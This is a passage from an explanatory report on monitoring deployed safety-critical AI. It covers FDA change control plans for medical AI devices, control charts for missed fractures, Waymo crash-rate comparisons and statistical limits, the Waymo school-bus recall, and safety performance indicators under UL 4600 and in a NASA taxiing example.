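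The protocol set the margin at ten percentage points, so Imvaria had to show with statistical confidence that neither sensitivity nor specificity had fallen by more than that in version 2. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly leaves unflagged. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1), so the update passed easily. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not good evidence that version 2 finds more cases than version 1.

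A margin this wide could allow performance to decline over several updates. With the same statistical uncertainty, a version that scored five points lower would also have passed. Three such updates, each compared only with the one before, would lower sensitivity from 41% to 26%. Fixed minimums prevent this, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity was above 30% and specificity above 80%, regardless of the previous version's results.

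### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use change plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a count by Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues. Of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a plan. For 72% of the plans, the public documents covered the planned changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates.

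A later review, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 170 devices with plans by April 2026. That total includes devices without AI, so it is not comparable with the 43. Thirty-four of the 170 were AI devices for radiology, and the FDA cleared 22 of those in 2025. For nine of the 34, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancy manually. A hospital checking whether its software may change under a plan could run into the same problem.

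### The wider lifecycle approach

Change plans are part of what the FDA calls its total product life cycle approach, in which it oversees a device from design to use on patients. The agency's chart, *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations*, has seven phases and lists drift detection under the last two, "operations and monitoring" and "real-world performance evaluation".

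In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that applies this approach to applications for AI-enabled device software. According to the FDA, the guidance recommends what documents a company should submit and how to manage a device through design, deployment and maintenance. *From Bench to Bedside*, an academic article on governing medical AI, notes that the draft also discusses plans for monitoring devices after sale, so that companies can detect drift and respond to safety problems.

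The FDA then asked for help with monitoring in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025). It observed that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. The agency asked which metrics people use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they respond when performance falls. It sought methods already used at scale in clinics.

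| FDA document | Published | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on change plans for AI devices | December 2024, reissued August 2025 | Final, not binding |
| Lifecycle guidance for AI device software | January 2025 | Still a draft |
| Request for comment on real-world performance | September 2025 | Closed on 1 December 2025; not guidance |
| Discussion paper on generative AI devices | August 2026 | Early consultation |

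The FDA did not include the lifecycle guidance among the final documents on the top-priority list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency now ranks finishing it among its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA (2026) again asked for views on monitoring after sale.

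### A control chart with small numbers

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations until they amount to a clear signal, is one answer to the FDA's question about triggers. Suppose an emergency department uses software to mark wrist fractures on X-rays, and a radiologist reads every image the next day. The department sees 20 fractures a week, and the software missed 10% of fractures in testing, so staff expect about two misses a week. They want to know soon if that number doubles to four.

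Each week they add the number of misses to a running total and subtract 3, the midpoint between two and four. The total never goes below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + misses − 3).

They investigate when the total reaches 5.

| Week | Misses | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 3, raised to zero | 0 |
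| 4 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 + 5 − 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 + 4 − 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 + 5 − 3 | 6: investigate |

No single week looks alarming. A rule that judged each week separately, with the usual limit of three standard deviations, would have reacted only to seven or more misses. If the true miss rate doubles to 20%, the cumulative chart takes about five weeks on average to raise an alarm, and the weekly rule takes about twelve. While the software performs as it did in testing, the cumulative chart gives a false alarm about once every six years. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

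The alarm shows that misses have become more common, but staff have to find out why. Perhaps the hospital bought an X-ray machine from another manufacturer. Radiologists could immediately start reading that machine's images themselves while the software company retrains its model. If the company's change plan covers new makes of machine, the company can release the retrained model as soon as it passes the agreed tests. Otherwise, the company probably needs a new clearance. If the misses are in children, for whom the software is not intended, the hospital should stop using it on them, since a change plan cannot add a new intended use.

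### Late and missing labels

The chart works only if somebody establishes which patients had a fracture. If the radiologist's readings arrived twelve weeks late, the alarm due in week 7 would come in week 19. If the software was missing four fractures a week instead of the usual two, it would miss about 24 more than usual during those twelve weeks.

Missing labels can hide the change altogether. Suppose the hospital drops the second reading and learns of a missed fracture only when the patient comes back in pain, as half of these patients do. The software now misses four fractures a week, but staff record two, the number they expect. The running total stays near zero, so on the chart the software appears to work as well as it did in testing.

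For some diseases, a long wait for a reliable diagnosis is unavoidable. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the agency's account of its original decision, states that the specialists who settled each patient's diagnosis had about a year of clinical information on average. A clinic that used diagnoses of this quality to track Fibresolve's misses would be evaluating the software as it was a year earlier, and Imvaria might have replaced that version since. While it waits for diagnoses, the clinic could track the share of scans the software marks as suggestive, much as a hospital can count sepsis alerts.

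### What adverse-event reports miss

Rules on reporting adverse events apply to all medical devices, with or without AI. These reports can reveal sudden, visible faults, such as software that returns no result or attaches a result to the wrong patient. They are much less suited to detecting drift, because someone must first notice that the software may have contributed to harm in a particular case.

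Fibresolve illustrates the difficulty. Version 1 missed 49 of the 83 patients with IPF in its test, and the FDA authorised it on those results, with a warning that doctors cannot use it to rule out the disease. So when a patient with an "Inconclusive" result turns out to have IPF, the doctor has seen nothing unusual. If sensitivity fell from 41% to 31%, the software would miss 69 of every 100 IPF cases instead of 59. Nobody could tell the ten extra misses from the other 59, and the diagnosis might come so late that the doctor no longer connected it with the software.

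Poor performance in a subgroup is at least as hard to find from adverse-event reports. Among patients whose lung capacity was above 75% of the expected value, who tend to have milder or earlier disease, both versions of Fibresolve detected only 11.8% of cases. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues could calculate this because they knew the diagnosis and lung capacity of both the patients the software classified correctly and those it missed. Adverse-event reports omit correct classifications, so even a complete set would not provide a failure rate for any group.

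### Faster updates and thinner evidence

Supporters of change plans can point out that a fixed model can become less accurate as patients and equipment change. A plan lets a company correct a known weakness without waiting for another review. It also commits the company to a pass mark before anyone knows how the new version performs, which makes it harder to choose a flattering test afterwards. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity", according to Eglovitch. They found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, and suspect that other, unidentified barriers hold companies back.

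One concern is that companies will build successive updates on weak initial evidence. FDA reviewers concluded that the original Fibresolve offered a "small probable benefit". They disagreed with the study's main goals, which compared the software's sensitivity with that of an expert panel but its specificity with a fixed target of 80%. The panel had used strict criteria, which gave it a sensitivity of only 13% for IPF and a specificity of 96%. Imvaria thus compared its software with the panel only on sensitivity, where the panel was easy to match, and set a specificity target well below the panel's. The test scans dated from 2005 to 2018, and the reviewers warned that the results might not hold for modern equipment. They required Imvaria to run a further study on modern scans after the product went on sale.

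Version 2 was then tested on the same 300 patients. This allowed a precise comparison between the versions but did not show how either performs on modern scans. The change plan did not cause that gap, and Imvaria might have used the same data in an ordinary application. With an ordinary application, however, FDA reviewers could have asked for newer scans before the update.

Congress barred companies from using unreviewed updates to a device as the basis for clearing a new product. A company that seeks clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a change plan must use the version the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer later changed under the plan.

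Less is publicly known about what happens after an update. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found no mention, in the public summaries of the 34 radiology devices, of continuous performance monitoring or a predefined level of drift that would trigger retraining. Manufacturers may have described such measures to the FDA in confidence, but hospitals cannot rely on safeguards they do not know about. The review recommends requiring standard public reporting of these controls for every plan.

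Congress told the FDA to assess its existing authority over the performance of AI devices after deployment and to report any changes in the law that it needs. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders want new approaches to monitoring, while others consider the FDA's existing powers sufficient.

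## Driverless cars: what miles on the road can prove

A company that runs driverless cars learns of most crashes immediately, whereas a clinic may wait a year for a diagnosis reliable enough to show that its software missed a case. The company also knows how far its cars have driven, so it can calculate how often crashes happen, which adverse-event reports do not allow. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the best-documented example. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now also operates in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

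Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS), but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and other companies do not, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's account of its own study. Without mileage, researchers cannot calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. They can only compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does.

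### The comparison with human drivers

Researchers count the crashes of a given severity involving driverless Waymo cars and divide by the miles those cars drove. They calculate the same rate for human drivers from police reports and official traffic estimates for the same counties. Multiplying the human rate by Waymo's mileage gives how many crashes to expect if average human drivers had covered the same distance.

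Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. Six months earlier, Waymo had reported 170.7 million.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

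The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, and they ignore uncertainty about the human rate. Chance has little effect on that rate because it is based on billions of miles, but mistakes in how researchers estimate it could matter much more.

The latest journal article on which Waymo bases its method is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found significantly lower rates than for human drivers for all three outcomes. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the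 11 crash types.

The newer data show a similar pattern. These are the most common types of injury crash:

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | −97% |
| Between vehicles moving side by side | 12 | 68 | −82% |
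| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |

### Choices that change the result

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that include mileage above raw incident reports, but warns that the studies' validity depends on how researchers build the benchmark and match the driving conditions. Waymo's figures show how much some of these choices matter.

Human crash rates vary widely by location. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates, and 1.95 in the corresponding parts of Phoenix. Waymo weights each city's rate by the miles its cars drove there. If it had applied the Phoenix rate everywhere, the expected number of injury crashes would have been 529, and the reduction would have been 65% instead of 82%.

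The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. None of its cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports a related concern among analysts that the cars travel only on city roads mapped in advance. The results are therefore poor evidence of how the cars would perform on freeways or in snowy winters.

An estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, human drivers would be expected to have 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true figure may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so it may understate its advantage on those measures.

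Crash severity matters because companies must report bumps that most drivers would ignore. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Comparing all reported collisions with police reports of human drivers' crashes would make Waymo look far worse than it is. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report some injury-free crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, but the exemption depends on what hit what. No human crash records follow the same rule, so Waymo (2025) announced that it would stop publishing the comparison that includes crashes of every severity.

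Researchers must also decide whether to count crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's figures and the human benchmark both include all of them. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the published totals do not show how often the Waymo car was in front. Leaving out crashes blamed on the other driver would probably improve Waymo's figures, but it would hide any harm caused by its cars braking in ways other drivers don't expect.

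An easier mistake is to compare a rate of crashed vehicles with a rate of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. The national rates are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A collision between a Waymo car and someone else's counts once against Waymo's mileage, so the fair comparison is with the crashed-vehicle rate of 3.3.

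Finally, the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Comparing Waymo with this average is reasonable for a city that wants fewer crashes overall. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different benchmark, and no suitable public data exist for one.

### Checks by insurers

The IIHS study is a useful check because its researchers made these choices independently. They removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the 736 remaining crashes, across all companies, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

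The results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more police-reportable crashes, but the sample was small. Waymo notes that Californian police records omit many crashes that only damage property, which may explain part of the San Francisco gap. But the same omissions affect Los Angeles, where IIHS found a 71% reduction, so differences in crash severity or in how the studies matched streets probably matter too.

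IIHS still relied on Waymo's mileage and on the crash reports that companies filed. Insurance claims provide a different record, which partly reflects fault because the claimant must hold the insured party responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of such claims over 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones.

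### What a record without failures proves

For the rarest and worst events, an assessor may have no failures to count. Suppose a system faces *n* independent trials and fails each with probability *p*. The probability that it gets through all of them without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

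*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a car passes 300 cyclists without hitting one, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Three thousand clean passes would lower the limit to 1 in 1,000.

The rule assumes that every trial carries the same risk, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that someone notices each failure. A fleet can easily break the second assumption. If a city-wide power cut turns off the traffic lights, for example, thousands of cars running the same software may all mishandle the situation on the same day.

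### The problem of fatal crashes

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to traffic deaths in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016). The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to do this. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reanalyses the problem and includes Kalra and Paddock's figures.

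Waymo's cars have now driven about 275 million miles. They were less than four million miles short of that at the end of June 2026 and were adding about 17 million a month. To meet the RAND standard, those miles must also be free of deaths. Waymo groups fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The combined category contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal.

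| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, if there were | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Even with no fatal crashes, the limit would only just match the human figure from 2013. That figure is also a rough benchmark, because it counts deaths rather than crashes and includes rural roads and freeways.

A very safe car could fail the RAND test. If its death rate were a fifth of the rate for human drivers, it would still have a 45% chance of at least one death within 275 million miles.

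Proving that a car is somewhat better than human drivers takes much longer. Let *h* be the human death rate and *r* the car's. Over *n* miles, the expected difference in deaths is *n*(*h* − *r*), and chance varies the car's own count by about √(*nr*). For 95% confidence the difference should be at least 1.645 times that variation, which gives

*n* = *r* × (1.645 ÷ (*h* − *r*))².

For a car that is 20% safer, this comes to about 5 billion miles. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would need another 23 years.

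Tests can supply some of the missing evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about those situations, but it cannot reveal kinds of fatal crash that only driverless cars would cause.

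### Why an update weakens the evidence

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software and several generations of hardware. Waymo pools them to estimate its overall effect on road safety. It uses separate tests and a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe to release.

The 3/*n* rule shows why the company cannot simply wait for road data on each version. The fleet drives about four million miles a week. After a week without a serious crash, the upper limit for a new version would be 0.75 serious crashes per million miles, more than three times the human rate of 0.21. Bringing the limit down to the human rate would take three and a half weeks without a serious crash, and by then the company might have released another update. For deaths, it would take 16 months without one.

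Pooling can also hide a worse version, as in the gas company's log. The longer the record, the less a bad update changes the overall rate. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over 10 million miles, the new version would have about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, but the overall rate since 2020 would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69.

A long record of improvement does not solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues studied how often safety drivers took control of test cars, and concluded that the falling rate was useful for planning but not for judging safety. The rate can fall over several years even if some updates make the car worse, and the latest update may be one of them.

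### Giving old miles partial credit

A small software change leaves most of the car's behaviour intact, so throwing away all earlier miles after each update would waste evidence, but counting them all would assume that the update did no harm. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference for the cases in between.

In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. Few people could justify such detailed starting probabilities. The conservative method needs only one or two statements that the assessor can defend, and uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them.

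Suppose that, before any road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the car is just slightly worse than they are. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is approximately

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × *e*^(−*hn*)),

where *h* is again the human death rate. This reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who started with only 10% confidence would need 476 million.

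Suppose the company updates the first version after it has driven those 69 million miles. The assessor has to state how likely the new version is to be no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles the new version would then have to drive without a death to reach the same 95% confidence.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
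| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of just 1% about the update requires 19 million miles because miles driven by the old version cannot reduce it. In the least favourable case, the old version was almost perfect and the update made it worse. We would then expect the old version to have a clean record, so only miles driven by the new version can provide evidence against this possibility.

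In the last row, the new version needs 170 million miles, far more than the 69 million the first version needed, because the calculation uses no direct evidence about the new version's design. If the assessor had independent grounds for 90% confidence in the new version, 69 million miles would again be enough.

However, the answer depends heavily on percentages that somebody has to choose. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the first on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Simulations and repeated tests of known situations could support the claim that an update did no harm. Such tests probably could not justify 99% confidence for a large change to a machine-learning system, but the method does show how much depends on that figure.

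*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to a change in driving conditions. In one example, a car with unchanged software moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter situations without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving helps less and less, because it cannot remove the remaining doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

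### The recall over stopped school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), so the public evidence came from people outside the company.

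Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025. On 10 December it filed a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) explains that the fault could make a car pass a school bus after slowing down or stopping for it. This suggests that the software often responded to the bus at first but then wrongly let the car continue.

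Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so these violations would not have appeared in its crash statistics. The cars could have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly do something that might one day kill a child. Crash rates measure harm that has already happened, and cars can repeat a dangerous behavior for a long time before it causes any.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo said the repair was complete. The inquiry is not a finding against the company, and Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

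The incidents after November 2025 are strong evidence that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they do not show whether it helped, because the cars were driving many more miles. Waymo's total mileage in Austin rose from 10.7 million at the end of 2025 to 21.1 million six months later. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same rate per mile, those six months would have produced almost as many violations as all the earlier years combined. Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the update even if it had no effect or helped somewhat.

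The lack of citations since March is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A citation requires a witness or a camera, and school buses run much less in summer. If Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped buses in that time and passed none illegally, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the rate of illegal passing at 0.3%. With only 100 buses, the limit would be 3%, which few parents would accept.

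The company could settle the question from the cars' logs by counting every stopped school bus the cars met and calculating the share they passed illegally, for each version of the software. That share could serve as a safety performance indicator. Reviewers would also have to look for buses that the software had failed to recognise, perhaps by comparing the logs with bus routes and video from the buses.

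*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a log of this kind for a system that decides when a car should intervene. Each entry records the software version, the driving conditions, the system's decision and the correct one. The paper shows that if a log records failures without their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. For school buses, such a log would count illegal passes and needless stops together. An update that reduced needless stops could then lower the total even if the cars illegally passed as many buses as before.

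## Safety cases tied to live measurements

A safety case, such as the one Waymo uses when deciding whether to release new software, starts from a top claim, perhaps that the cars are acceptably safe in Austin. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. One might be that a car stays stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Engineers cite evidence for each narrow claim, such as test-track results, and state their assumptions, such as that the cameras can see the lights. A failure on the road then contradicts a particular claim, and engineers can trace which wider claims relied on it.

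Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other industries with dangerous equipment followed. Engineers are supposed to maintain the case from the start of development until they scrap the system, but it can become what critics call "paper safety" or "shelf-ware", a document that people approve and then forget.

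A safety case can become false if nobody updates it. Denney, Menzies and Pai point out in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2023) that engineers typically use safety cases to certify a system at design time, although systems change in operation. One such change is practical drift, which Denney and Pai, in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), compare to motorists keeping up with traffic that exceeds the speed limit. Operators relax a safeguard slightly to save time. Nothing bad happens, because other safeguards remain, so they relax another. The system still appears safe, but its risk is now higher than anyone approved.

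Changes in a system's surroundings can be just as hard to notice. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a shift in a system's inputs may not make the system unsafe immediately, but it may invalidate the data engineers used to set a warning threshold. The warning might then come too late. Keeping a safety case current by hand is also costly and error-prone, according to a survey cited in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025).

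### Indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars, mining and farm machines, and lightweight drones. It requires manufacturers to attach safety performance indicators to their safety cases. Philip Koopman's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that a measurement qualifies only if it has a threshold and a claim in the safety case depends on it. Smooth cornering is worth measuring for passengers' comfort, but it doesn't qualify unless the safety case includes a claim that depends on it. The share of pedestrians that a camera misses doesn't qualify until engineers set a threshold based on how many misses the rest of the car can tolerate.

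A breach of the threshold means the safety case needs revision, but some breaches are visible only in data from a whole fleet. For example, if the case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may not be a breach, so engineers have to check whether the rate across the fleet exceeds the threshold.

A safety performance indicator is much better at showing that a claim is false than that it is true. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false even while its indicator stays within limits, because the indicator detects only some of the ways the claim can fail. A large safety case also contains more claims than engineers can feasibly monitor.

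UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which count events that tend to come before harm, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. It does not allow manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone. They must also record which version of the product each reading came from, and consider whether a software update requires different indicators.

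Some carmakers already monitor leading events in cars they have sold. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which a car brings itself to a safe state because it cannot continue normally. BMW reports that its Personal Pilot L3 system is operating within expected norms, though this is the manufacturer's own judgement.

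### An invented example: driverless trucks in a warehouse

Suppose a company runs driverless trucks in a warehouse where people also work. About 2,000 times a week, someone walks into a truck's path. A camera system should recognise the person and slow the truck. If it fails, a laser scanner on the bumper should trigger an emergency stop. The company tolerates at most one collision per million encounters, or about one every ten years.

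| Claim (invented) | Evidence before release | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 collision per million encounters | The two claims below | The camera system and the scanner do not fail for the same reason |
| The camera system misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | 10 misses in 20,000 filmed encounters | The lighting resembles that in the films |
| The scanner fails to stop the truck at most once in 1,000 times | 3 failures in 10,000 trials with a dummy at full speed | The floor is dry |

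A collision requires both devices to fail. If each fails at most once in 1,000 times, and their failures are unrelated, they fail together at most once in a million times.

Nobody watches every encounter, so the company cannot count the camera system's misses directly. But nearly every miss leads to an emergency stop, which the truck records, so the company uses the number of emergency stops for people in four weeks as its indicator. The trucks have about 8,000 encounters in that time. The claimed limit on the miss rate would allow 8 misses, and the rate measured in the release test would give about 4. The company sets the threshold at 8 stops and investigates if there are more. If the camera system performs as it did in testing, the count will exceed the threshold by chance about once every three and a half years. If the miss rate rises to 2 in 1,000, a four-week count has a 98% chance of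 exceeding the threshold.

In November the trucks make 15 emergency stops. The scanner has prevented every collision, but at this rate the company should expect a collision about every five years, twice as often as it tolerates. According to the logs, 12 of the 15 stops happened in the loading bay in the late afternoon. The company fitted transparent doors there in the summer, and low sun now shines into the cameras, so the assumption about lighting is false.

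The company can keep the trucks out of the bay in the late afternoon. This takes minutes to arrange, and the other 3 stops are well within the limit. The company can also repair the problem by hanging blinds, or by retraining the camera system on images with glare and repeating the release test.

The company could also re-argue the case, which means leaving the trucks as they are and looking for better evidence that they are safe enough. Trucks move slowly in the loading bay, so engineers could test the scanner at that speed. If it stopped the truck in all 10,000 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 3 in 10,000. Combining that limit with the old figure for the rest of the warehouse gives

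(3/8,000 × 1/1,000) + (12/8,000 × 3/10,000) ≈ 0.8 collisions per million encounters,

which meets the target. But the calculation is valid only if the sunlight that dazzles the cameras does not also disturb the laser scanner, so the engineers would have to repeat the trials in low sun. Re-arguing is a legitimate response to a breach. Because it lets the trucks carry on as before, it is also the most tempting one, and someone who does not run the trucks should approve it.

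Companies with vehicles on public roads can choose from more restrictions. Ratiu and colleagues list lowering speeds, closing certain areas to the vehicles and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet.

### NASA's taxiing aircraft

Denney and Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, derive indicators from a more detailed model of risk. They draw it as a bow tie, with causes on the left, the hazard in the middle, consequences on the right, and safety barriers on the paths between them. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and a controller keeps it near the centreline of the runway. The hazard is straying too far from the centreline, and the consequence is running off the side of the runway. Possible causes include a controller fault and runway markings not visible to the camera. Four barriers should prevent the hazard,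 and a fifth, emergency braking, should keep the aircraft on the runway if the others fail.

Each indicator consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure. In the example, the target is at most one overrun per million taxi operations. If a tenth of all operations take place at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility, the indicator for those conditions is at most one overrun in 100,000 operations. Collecting data on that many operations would take a very long time, so Denney and Pai also derive indicators for the barriers, which can fail without causing an accident.

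One barrier should switch off the neural network when its estimates become unreliable. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%, and the threshold is at most 2 failures in 10 operations. Suppose that operators then let the aircraft stray further before this barrier acts, so that it clears the runway sooner. The metric goes on counting violations of the original requirement, and it records 4 failures in 10 operations. Bayesian updating, which here amounts to adding the new results to the old, gives a revised success rate of

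(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 71%.

The estimated chance of unreadable markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. The risk model combines these changes and raises the probability of an overrun from 16 to 24 per million operations, 1.49 times the approved level. The risk category is still "low", so a manager who checked only the category would miss the increase. If operators also delay emergency braking, the probability reaches 240 per million, 15 times the approved level. The operation now breaches its safety target, although no aircraft has overrun the runway.

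The numbers are illustrative, but they show how indicators can mislead. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time, as it did in testing, would have a 47% chance of failing more than twice in 10 operations, so the threshold would cause frequent false alarms. The example also counts the six operations without a failure as successes for the barrier, yet assumes that the markings were unreadable only four times. If the barrier was needed only those four times, it failed every time, and the revised success rate is 67%. The approved risk of 16 per million is also higher than the example's limit of 10 per million for these conditions.

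Denney and Pai also define formally what it means for the indicators and the safety case to be consistent. They use two operations. *F* takes an argument and extracts its indicators. *G* takes a set of indicators and builds a basic argument around them, which states that the consequences are acceptable because the causes are rare enough and the barriers work. Consistency requires that

*F* followed by *G* ≤ identity, and *G* followed by *F* = identity.

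The first condition requires an argument rebuilt from its own indicators to be a simpler version of the original, which may contain further reasoning. The second requires that building an argument from a set of indicators and then extracting its indicators returns the same set, so every measurable part of the argument has an indicator.

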